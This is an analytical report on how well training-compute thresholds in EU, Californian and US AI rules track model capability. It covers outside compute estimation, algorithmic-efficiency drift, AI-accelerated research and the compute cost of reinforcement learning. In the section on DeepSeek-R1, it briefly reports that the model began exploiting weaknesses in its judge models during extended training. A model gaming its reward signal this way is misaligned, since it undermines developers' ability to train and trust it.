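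The 10^23 figure comes from a passage in the Act's preamble about models with at least a billion parameters. The Commission's compute estimates for eight models of roughly that size ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. Its draft had proposed 10^22, according to Mayer Brown (2025), but the Commission decided that the examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups and didn't represent the models the Act was meant to cover.

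The guidelines allow for the indicator to be wrong in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and a versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 can be. The 10^23 test counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which is narrower than the count for systemic risk. The operations used to generate synthetic text in the example above would count towards 10^25 but apparently not towards 10^23.

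The Commission also uses training compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication that this has happened. The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number would treat large and small models unequally.

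Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. A company modifying Llama without that information would therefore face a threshold almost four times lower than a company that had it.

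A modifier that becomes a provider normally must document only its own changes. If the original model had systemic risk, though, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess the risks of the new version. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change. It acknowledges that few modifications currently use a third as much compute as training the original model did.

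Changes that use far less compute than the one-third threshold can still improve a model. Erben and colleagues describe a stage in the training of Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama, that taught it to prefer better answers. The stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, around one part in 80,000 of the original training compute, and raised the average test score modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2.

SB 53 applies to a developer that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The law's definition of a frontier model counts compute used for later modifications but sets no comparable fraction for them.

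### Estimating a total from outside

Outsiders can estimate an undisclosed total with the formula 6ND if they know the number of active parameters (N) and training tokens (D). The formula is quite accurate for ordinary language models. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while a more detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25. Having to guess the inputs is a bigger problem because errors in them multiply. An outsider who overestimates both parameters and tokens by a factor of two will overestimate the compute by a factor of four.

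The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform per second in ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves, typically between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Thirty days on a cluster of that size would yield about 8 × 10^24 operations at 20% utilisation and 2.5 × 10^25 at 60%, so an outsider who didn't know the utilisation couldn't tell whether such a run had crossed the European threshold, even if they knew everything else. The number format adds to the uncertainty, since chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

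One of the Commission's examples shows how an assumed utilisation can mislead. The Commission estimates that training a language model with a billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 operations, based on 370,000 chip-hours at 50% utilisation. By the 6ND formula, a model that size would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest token count in the Commission's other examples. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or they also did work that the formula doesn't count, such as running a teacher model.

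When developers disclose enough to use both methods, the results are fairly close. Erben and colleagues compared the methods for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the two methods stayed within a factor of two even when researchers had to guess some inputs. A gap of that size is tolerable when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but much too wide for a model near one of them. The comparison also relies on unusually open developers, so errors could well be larger for secretive ones. Anthropic has said that public estimates for its models have typically been too high.

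Estimates from chip records and from parameters and tokens can also differ when both are accurate. Chip records cover everything the hardware did, including work that the European guidelines exclude, while a calculation from parameters and tokens can separate the stages of training. Erben and colleagues therefore wanted developers to report both figures and the regulator to use their geometric mean, but the Commission let developers choose the method.

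Outside estimates of training compute may not measure the quantity the law defines. Epoch AI, which maintains the most widely used public database, adds pretraining and post-training compute but leaves out synthetic data generation, which the EU includes. Only 44 of the 70 notable models from 2023 had a compute figure in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The report also counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, whereas a regulator might count each released version separately.

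If nothing is known about the training, an outsider can work backwards from a model's test scores to the compute that would normally produce them. Erben and colleagues suggest this as a way to spot developers that under-report their compute. But Mertens and colleagues found a wide spread in efficiency, so an unexpectedly good score may only mean that the developer trained its model efficiently. Researchers also can't use such estimates to test whether compute predicts capability, because the estimates are based on assuming that it does.

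## How fast do better algorithms reduce the compute that a capability needs?

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same number of operations, so even an accurate count of training compute corresponds to a different level of capability each year. The faster they do this, the sooner a fixed legal threshold goes out of date.

### Effective compute and the drift formula

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets per unit of training compute. Researchers usually measure it by holding capability fixed and working out how much compute it takes. Suppose a certain level of capability took C0 operations at a reference date, and takes C(t) operations t years later with the methods of that time. Algorithmic efficiency relative to the reference date is then:

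A(t) = C0 / C(t)

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by A(t), the algorithmic efficiency at time t relative to a base year. If efficiency has risen tenfold since 2023, a model trained today with 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 10^26 in 2023 terms, so it should be about as capable as a model trained with 10^26 operations using 2023 methods. "Algorithmic" is used loosely here to cover better training data as well as better model designs.

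If efficiency grows by the same factor g every year, then A(t) = g^t, and the compute needed for the original capability is:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

Executive Order 14110 set the American threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, about 3.1 years before December 2026. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), it has risen about 30-fold since then, so a capability that required 10^26 operations in 2023 now takes about 3 × 10^24. If efficiency grows sixfold each year (g = 6), it has risen nearly 260-fold, and the same capability takes about 4 × 10^23. Both figures are below the lower European threshold of 10^25.

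The European threshold dates from June 2024. By the same formula, the capability it represented then now takes about 6 × 10^23 operations to reach if g = 3, and about 10^23 if g = 6. The European Commission uses the second number to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all.

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, it rises tenfold in ln(10)/ln(g) years, which is 2.1 years at g = 3 and 1.3 years at g = 6. The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds therefore equals about one to two years of algorithmic progress.

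No known model had been trained with 10^26 operations by October 2023, so the capability that the American threshold stood for has to be estimated. GPT-4, trained with about a fifth as much compute, scores 1.60 on the capability scale described earlier. Adding k × ln(5), with k = 0.168, to adjust for the difference in compute gives about 1.87. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and the October 2024 version scored 1.97, so a commercial model had passed the estimated level about a year after the order.

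The drift formula's main assumption is that a single factor, g, applies to every capability and at every scale. Zhang and colleagues saw the ceiling rise for mathematics but hold on most other benchmarks, which is reason to doubt that one g fits every capability. The g for hacking could be well above the average, and the g for factual knowledge of viruses could be below it. Researchers have mostly estimated g for general ability, so a regulator can only guess how well their figures apply to a specific danger.

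The formula also requires that g stay constant over time and that developers have the improved methods. If one company keeps a discovery secret, the compute requirement falls only for that company.

### The historical estimate

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It is based on more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, all on Wikitext or Penn Treebank, two standard collections of text for measuring loss. The paper fits scaling laws with extra terms for progress over time, to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods.

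The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. A halving time of h months means that the compute needed falls by a factor of g = 2^(12/h) each year, so the central estimate is g = 2.8, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement in performance than better algorithms did.

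The estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold over eleven years. Compute and algorithms improved together during that time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this kind of bias might reduce the total by a factor of ten, which would lower g from about 2.5 to about 2.0.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 8-month halving time with two similar figures, a guess of about 4× a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3× a year that researchers derived from the prices of open models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first figure is a guess and the second relies on prices, which mostly reflect what it costs to run a model. A developer can lower that cost by training a smaller model on more text, which needn't save any training compute.

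Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Ivanov estimated how much this matters in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from its release date and its base model's pretraining loss. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. If closed models behave similarly, an estimate of g based on loss misses roughly half of the recent growth in capability.

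### The estimate from benchmark scores

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated g from capability scores, which do reflect post-training. Their equation is capability = k × ln(compute) + b, where b represents the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They fixed k at the Llama average and calculated b for other models. Among the most capable models at each date, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year.

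To turn this into a compute saving, set capability equal in two successive years. The rise in b has to cancel the fall in k × ln(compute), so:

g = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This is consistent with an independent estimate of growth in compute. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and subtracting the contribution of better algorithms leaves about 0.25 for growth in compute. At k = 0.168, compute would have to grow 4.5-fold each year to produce that gain. The independent estimate, for notable models, is 4.1-fold a year.

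The estimate of g is very uncertain, though, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. g is about 5 with k from the original Llama family, 4 with Llama 2, and 20 with Llama 3.1. Including statistical error, the range runs from 1 to 50. If g is 1, the American threshold hasn't drifted, but if g is 50, the 2023 capability would now take about 5 × 10^20 operations, or under $400 of computing at the price Heim and Koessler assumed. The upper end can't be right for the whole period. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

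The paper also estimates the rate from the models with the highest b at each date, even if those models weren't the most capable. This gives about 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×. This rate may be more relevant to under-inclusion, because an unusually efficient developer is the most likely to reach a dangerous capability below a threshold.

Part of the sixfold gain comes from computation at run time. Every model that advanced the frontier in the data after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which does extra computation before it answers. The equation contains only training compute, so any benefit from this extra computation is included in b. The whole gain counts as algorithmic efficiency under the definition above, but g = 6 partly reflects a shift in where developers use compute.

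The pace of progress may not have been steady. Progress at the frontier was 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, a 1.95-fold acceleration. This is just short of the study's twofold threshold for detecting an acceleration. The method also falsely detected one in 38% of simulations that had none, so the exact date and size of the change are not very reliable.

### Which improvements produced the gains?

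In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They trained small models with one modern component removed at a time, such as the method for keeping signals inside the network at a stable size, or the rule for adjusting parameters. They then measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same loss.

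Most of the components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped, so a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as an older type of network, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Adding improvements from other studies still left the total below 100-fold for small models, far from 22,000-fold.

Two changes explain most of the difference. The first was the switch from the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as their Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 2.5, which takes a bigger model. They extrapolate that the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352 at the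 compute levels of 2023.

The second was a better way to divide compute between parameters and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. This correction required no new design, and by 2023 it had reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7. It saved almost nothing at small scales, where the two recipes are nearly the same.

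Together, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very long because their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 14,000 times as many.

They left improvements in data out of that total because they considered the published estimates, of up to 3-fold, too uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the effect of data directly. They trained models on combinations of public model-building recipes and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025. They couldn't compare losses, because the models had learned from different text, so they used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

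At 10^19 operations, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 between 2019 and 2025, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, dataset builders started with scrapes of the whole web and trained a separate program to select the text most likely to improve a model.

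The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so multiplying them is reasonable and gives a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or g = 1.9. Patel and Han add that saving compute was probably not the main benefit of new model designs. Many of these designs prevented failures that would have made very large training runs impossible, and an estimate of g does not include that benefit.

### What scale does to the worked example

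The table applies each estimate to the American threshold. The last column shows how much compute would now be needed to match the capability of an October 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations.

| Basis of the estimate | g per year | Operations needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed gains, 2017–2023, without the Transformer and the rebalancing of data | 1.2 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Small models on ten benchmarks, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
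| Loss on two text collections, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Amodei's guess | 4 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Capability scores of the most capable models | 6 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Capability scores of the most efficient models | 9 | 1 × 10^23 |

The first row is a deliberately low case. By October 2023, developers were already using Transformers, and Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe was public. The compute they needed already reflected both improvements, so neither can lower it again. Removing both from the 3,360-fold total leaves about 2.6-fold over six years, or 17% a year. This is surely too slow for the years since 2023, because it excludes better data and all post-training. But much of the historical average came from one-time inventions, so the rate since the order depends on whether developers have found others as large.

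Gundlach and colleagues replace the single factor with a function, f(C), so that new methods need C / f(C) operations to match what the old methods do with C. For the American threshold, this means that today's methods need 10^26 / f(10^26) operations to match what the methods of October 2023 did with 10^26. Nobody outside the leading companies has the data to calculate f(10^26). Ho and colleagues assumed that g was the same at every scale because they had too few models to test this, and they warned that compute requirements might fall faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21.

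Scale also affects the figures that companies quote. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how companies probably measure efficiency. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so it reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain.

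That gain applies to the new, larger model. If the company instead used its 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 operations, matching that model with the 2025 methods might take 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. The relevant figure for a legal threshold is the compute that the 2026 methods need to reproduce the old model. If the gain keeps shrinking with scale at the rate these numbers imply, the 2026 methods would need about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, a gain of only 2.1-fold. Over three years, annual gains of 3.3-fold would compound to about 37-fold, and gains of 2.1-fold to about 9-fold. Calculating drift from efficiency gains at the frontier may therefore overstate it considerably.

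Suppose that in the worked example g is 6 for models that need more than 10^25 operations and 3 for smaller ones. The compute requirement then falls from 10^26 to 10^25 in 1.3 years and more slowly after that, reaching about 1.4 × 10^24 in December 2026. This is three or four times higher than with g = 6 throughout. The drift is still large, but developers with little compute benefit from it later than the simple formula predicts.

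Better design favours large models, but Patel and Han think that careful data filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. A large model can tolerate worse text, and filtering too strictly forces a developer to repeat the same text many times, which makes training less effective. Researchers haven't yet measured the gains from data and design together anywhere near the legal thresholds.

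### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the first detailed record of pretraining progress inside a leading company. It gives the log-perplexity, or average loss per token, of OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76.

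METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. A fit with two straight lines shows loss falling by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Under an ordinary scaling law, steady growth in compute should produce smaller and smaller falls in loss, so a sharp acceleration is surprising.

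Loss falls both when a developer uses more compute and when its methods improve, and nobody can separate the two effects without knowing each model's training compute. We therefore cannot conclude that g has risen sevenfold.

OpenAI's loss figures alone can't establish what share of the improvement came from better algorithms, because the answer depends on how much loss a perfect model would still have. Earlier figures suggested that ten times more compute removes about 29% of avoidable loss. If that also holds for OpenAI's code, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is roughly equivalent to 7 times more effective compute if the minimum loss is 0.3, and 85 times more if it is 0.6. A sevenfold increase in actual training compute would then explain the whole improvement in the first case but, on a logarithmic scale, less than half of it in the second.

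The timing may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use much more of the compute it already had. The record fits this account quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall with GPT-5.3. If gw is right, the recent gains were partly delayed ones, so the average since 2022 is more informative than the slope since February.

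Some of the break could be an artefact. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in the flat period, though it wouldn't produce a break in 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and critics have pointed out that newer models train on more code. Ivanov's results for open models changed little whether he measured loss on code, web text or other material, which is mildly reassuring.

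Capability indices haven't broken their trend in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while most benchmark tasks let it generate many. An advance in pretraining could therefore lower loss a lot but raise an index only a little. METR published the hypothesis in a research note, which received less review than its usual reports.

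### What AI-run research could do to g

AI models now do a growing share of the research that makes AI models more efficient. If they double the speed of that research, the developer makes two years of progress in one, so g is squared, rising from 3 to 9 or from 6 to 36. In general, speeding up the research by a factor of s turns g into g^s.

Faster coding and more ideas don't speed up research by the same factor, since researchers also need compute to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

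software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes work done by AI. If AI quadruples the labour and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. That would raise g from 3 to about 10. One more year at that rate would cut the compute requirement from 3 × 10^24 operations to about 3 × 10^23, instead of about 10^24 at the old rate.

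The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to Tadepalli, METR estimated that research had accelerated over the past year and credited 80% of the acceleration to AI. He argues that a company with more productive researchers would also buy them more compute for experiments, and that counting this compute separately lowers AI's share to below half.

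nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread running since 2024. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, its acceleration was a one-time increase and gives no reason to expect g to keep rising.

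Whether g can keep rising depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Davidson measures this with r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If AI does the research and r is above 1, each improvement adds enough research effort to bring the next one sooner, even without more hardware. If r is below 1, progress slows. Improvements that help only at large scale make r look higher than it would be with fixed hardware, but Davidson thinks the error is small if companies measure their gains every few months, because compute grows little in that time.

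Automated research could help first with data. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that AI could improve training data largely by trial and error, training many small models on different selections of text and keeping the selections that work. But the supply of human writing is limited, and so is the gain from selecting it better. Further progress would then depend on how well synthetic text can replace human writing, which Patel and Han did not test.

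## How much capability does reinforcement learning add, and for how much compute?

The drift formula assumes that better methods reduce the compute needed for every capability at the same rate. Reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers affected capabilities much more unevenly. From late 2024 it raised scores in mathematics, programming and science by about as much as a tenfold or larger increase in pretraining compute would have. At first it added only a few percent to a model's training compute, so the total used for legal thresholds hardly changed.

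### How a model learns from checkable tasks

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents the method in unusual detail. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, took V3-Base, a pretrained model with 37 billion active parameters, and trained it with RL alone to produce a model called R1-Zero. Each training step had five parts:

1. The software picked 32 questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems with a single number as the result, or programming problems with a set of tests.
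2. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, 512 in all. Every attempt consisted of some reasoning followed by an answer.
3. A simple program scored the attempts by comparing the result with the known answer or running the code against the tests. It also gave credit for following the required format.
4. The software compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

   advantage = (score − average score of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

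5. It then adjusted the parameters to make the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. Each adjustment was kept small by a limit on how much credit one change could earn and by a penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every attempt scores the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

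RL depends on good pretraining because the model has to produce some correct answers for RL to reinforce. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has only a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance. R1-Zero started RL training with an average score of 15.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, and reached 77.9% after 10,400 steps. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, so some of the gain came from extra computation at run time.

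The method also needs a reliable checker, and this affects what abilities it can improve. To train R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek used other models to judge qualities such as helpfulness. It used these judges only for the last 400 steps, because R1 began to exploit their weaknesses when training with them went on for longer. DeepSeek also did little RL on software engineering, because the tests took too long to run.

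A developer can check an exploit quickly and cheaply by running it on a test machine, but checking laboratory work with viruses is slower and more expensive. RL could therefore weaken the link between compute and danger much more for cyberattacks than for biology, although a developer can still train a model on written biology questions.

### What DeepSeek's reinforcement learning cost

For each token of an attempt, DeepSeek's method takes the usual 2N operations to generate it and 6N to train on it, plus 2N to run it through the earlier copy of the model, for a total of 10N.

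DeepSeek limited attempts to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. If every attempt had reached the limit, the whole run would have covered about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens:

10 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (2.1 × 10^11) ≈ 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP

Pretraining V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the 6ND formula, so the RL took at most about 2.4% as much compute. The calculation leaves out some of the extra compute needed to process very long texts, but most attempts were well below the length limit. Epoch AI's estimate of one-fifth looks several times too high.

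Chip time gives a similar estimate. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, plus about 5,000 chip-hours to create fine-tuning data. The total is roughly 147,000 chip-hours, or just under $300,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining V3, so the later work added 5.5%. The share is probably higher in chip-hours than in operations because chips run well below their peak speed when they generate text one token at a time.

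DeepSeek released V3-Base openly, so another company could have done the same work. The European Commission's one-third rule would not normally have made that company the provider of the new model, because it would have used only a few percent of the compute used to train V3-Base.

The operation count also depends on the RL method. Some developers train a critic, a second network that predicts how well an attempt will turn out. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that a critic is usually about as large as the model itself, which adds a lot of computation. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without a critic in more than 1,200 runs. With little compute, a critic can reduce the number of attempts enough to offset the computation it adds. Training without one can reach the same performance with less computation when a lot of compute is available. Two developers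 could therefore reach the same performance with noticeably different operation counts.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Percentages on different tests are hard to compare with each other or with the effect of more pretraining. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. Suppose a model trained with C operations improves after some change to its post-training or use, and that a model without the change would need C' operations to do equally well. Then:

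compute-equivalent gain = C' / C

A gain of 5 means that the change helped as much as five times more training compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from results in other papers, without running their own experiments. Those results often gave only a minimum gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times more training compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute at least 20-fold.

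| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Above 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Above 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
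| InstructGPT, trained on human examples and then with RL on human preferences | Above 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate models trained to reason at length. They show that adding less than 1% of the original compute could already produce large gains. The measure's main weakness shows in InstructGPT, which gained enormously on one kind of task and nothing on others, whereas more pretraining tends to help with almost everything.

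A broad index partly avoids this problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues used, and GPT-5 scores 2.65. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI gives them 130 and 150. One unit on the first scale is therefore worth about 24 ECI points. Ho and colleagues found that ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units, which is about 9.2 points, so:

compute-equivalent gain ≈ 10^(rise in ECI / 9.2)

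The three generations of Llama models gave different values, equivalent to between 6.6 and 11 points for a tenfold increase in compute, so the formula is very imprecise for large increases.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the newer and better model probably took fewer operations to train, which had not happened with any earlier GPT.

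Until recently, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would have produced an equally good model for about a ninth of the total cost.

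On the public ECI, GPT-4.5 scores 137.2 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. By the formula above, OpenAI would have needed about 25 times GPT-4.5's compute to close that gap through pretraining alone.

Epoch AI inferred the training compute of both models, and it describes the tenfold saving as a rough estimate that is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark. The direction of the comparison seems fairly safe, though. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the earlier GPT trend, but OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5.

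Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked the time, the training tasks and the compute for experiments. Each attempt takes more compute to generate with a larger model. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

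A smaller final training run doesn't mean OpenAI used less compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Much of that paid for experiments, most of which the European count leaves out.

### Models with equal pretraining loss and unequal ability

The effect of RL is easiest to see by comparing two versions of the same pretrained model, one with a lot of RL and one with little. o1 and GPT-4o may be such a pair. According to Epoch AI, o1 scored 77% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 50%. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1's extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. By the formula above, 10% more pretraining compute would have added only about 0.4 ECI points.

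That comparison assumed that OpenAI had built o1 on GPT-4o, which outsiders couldn't confirm. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published data that fits the assumption. His article compares pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The losses and scores in the table come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article. The last column applies the formula above.

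| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | Compute-equivalent gain over the first model in its group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | – |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | – |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 48 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | about 250 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 12 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so losses are only comparable within a company. OpenAI's models improved both with and without a lower loss. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, while o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o and scored 15.5 points higher. o3 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5 but beat it by 12 points, so a rule setting a minimum loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3.

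The public ECI, which Epoch AI calculates separately, gives nearly the same scores, 137.2 for GPT-4.5 and 146.8 for o3, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. It also puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 141.6 compared with 130. The small step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.6 Sonnet is within the margin of error.

The compute-equivalent gains are less certain. The figure for o3 relies on a long extrapolation, and using the highest or lowest Llama values would change it to about 100 or over 2,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and o3 also reason at length before answering, so the last column combines the effects of training and of extra compute at run time.

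The losses also don't show how much compute each model took. Epoch AI estimates that o3 took less than three times the training compute of GPT-4, or below about 6 × 10^25 operations. Mertens and colleagues used estimates that put GPT-4.5 far above 10^26. If both sets of estimates are right, the American threshold would cover GPT-4.5 but miss o3, the more capable model.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as explaining that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. After pretraining, RL can add a great deal of capability without changing the loss.

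### Does the proxy recover as reinforcement learning grows?

This was arguably a one-time disruption. RL added so much capability with so little compute because developers had barely used it. As they scale it up, its operations add to the total that the laws count, and further progress should show up in that total again.

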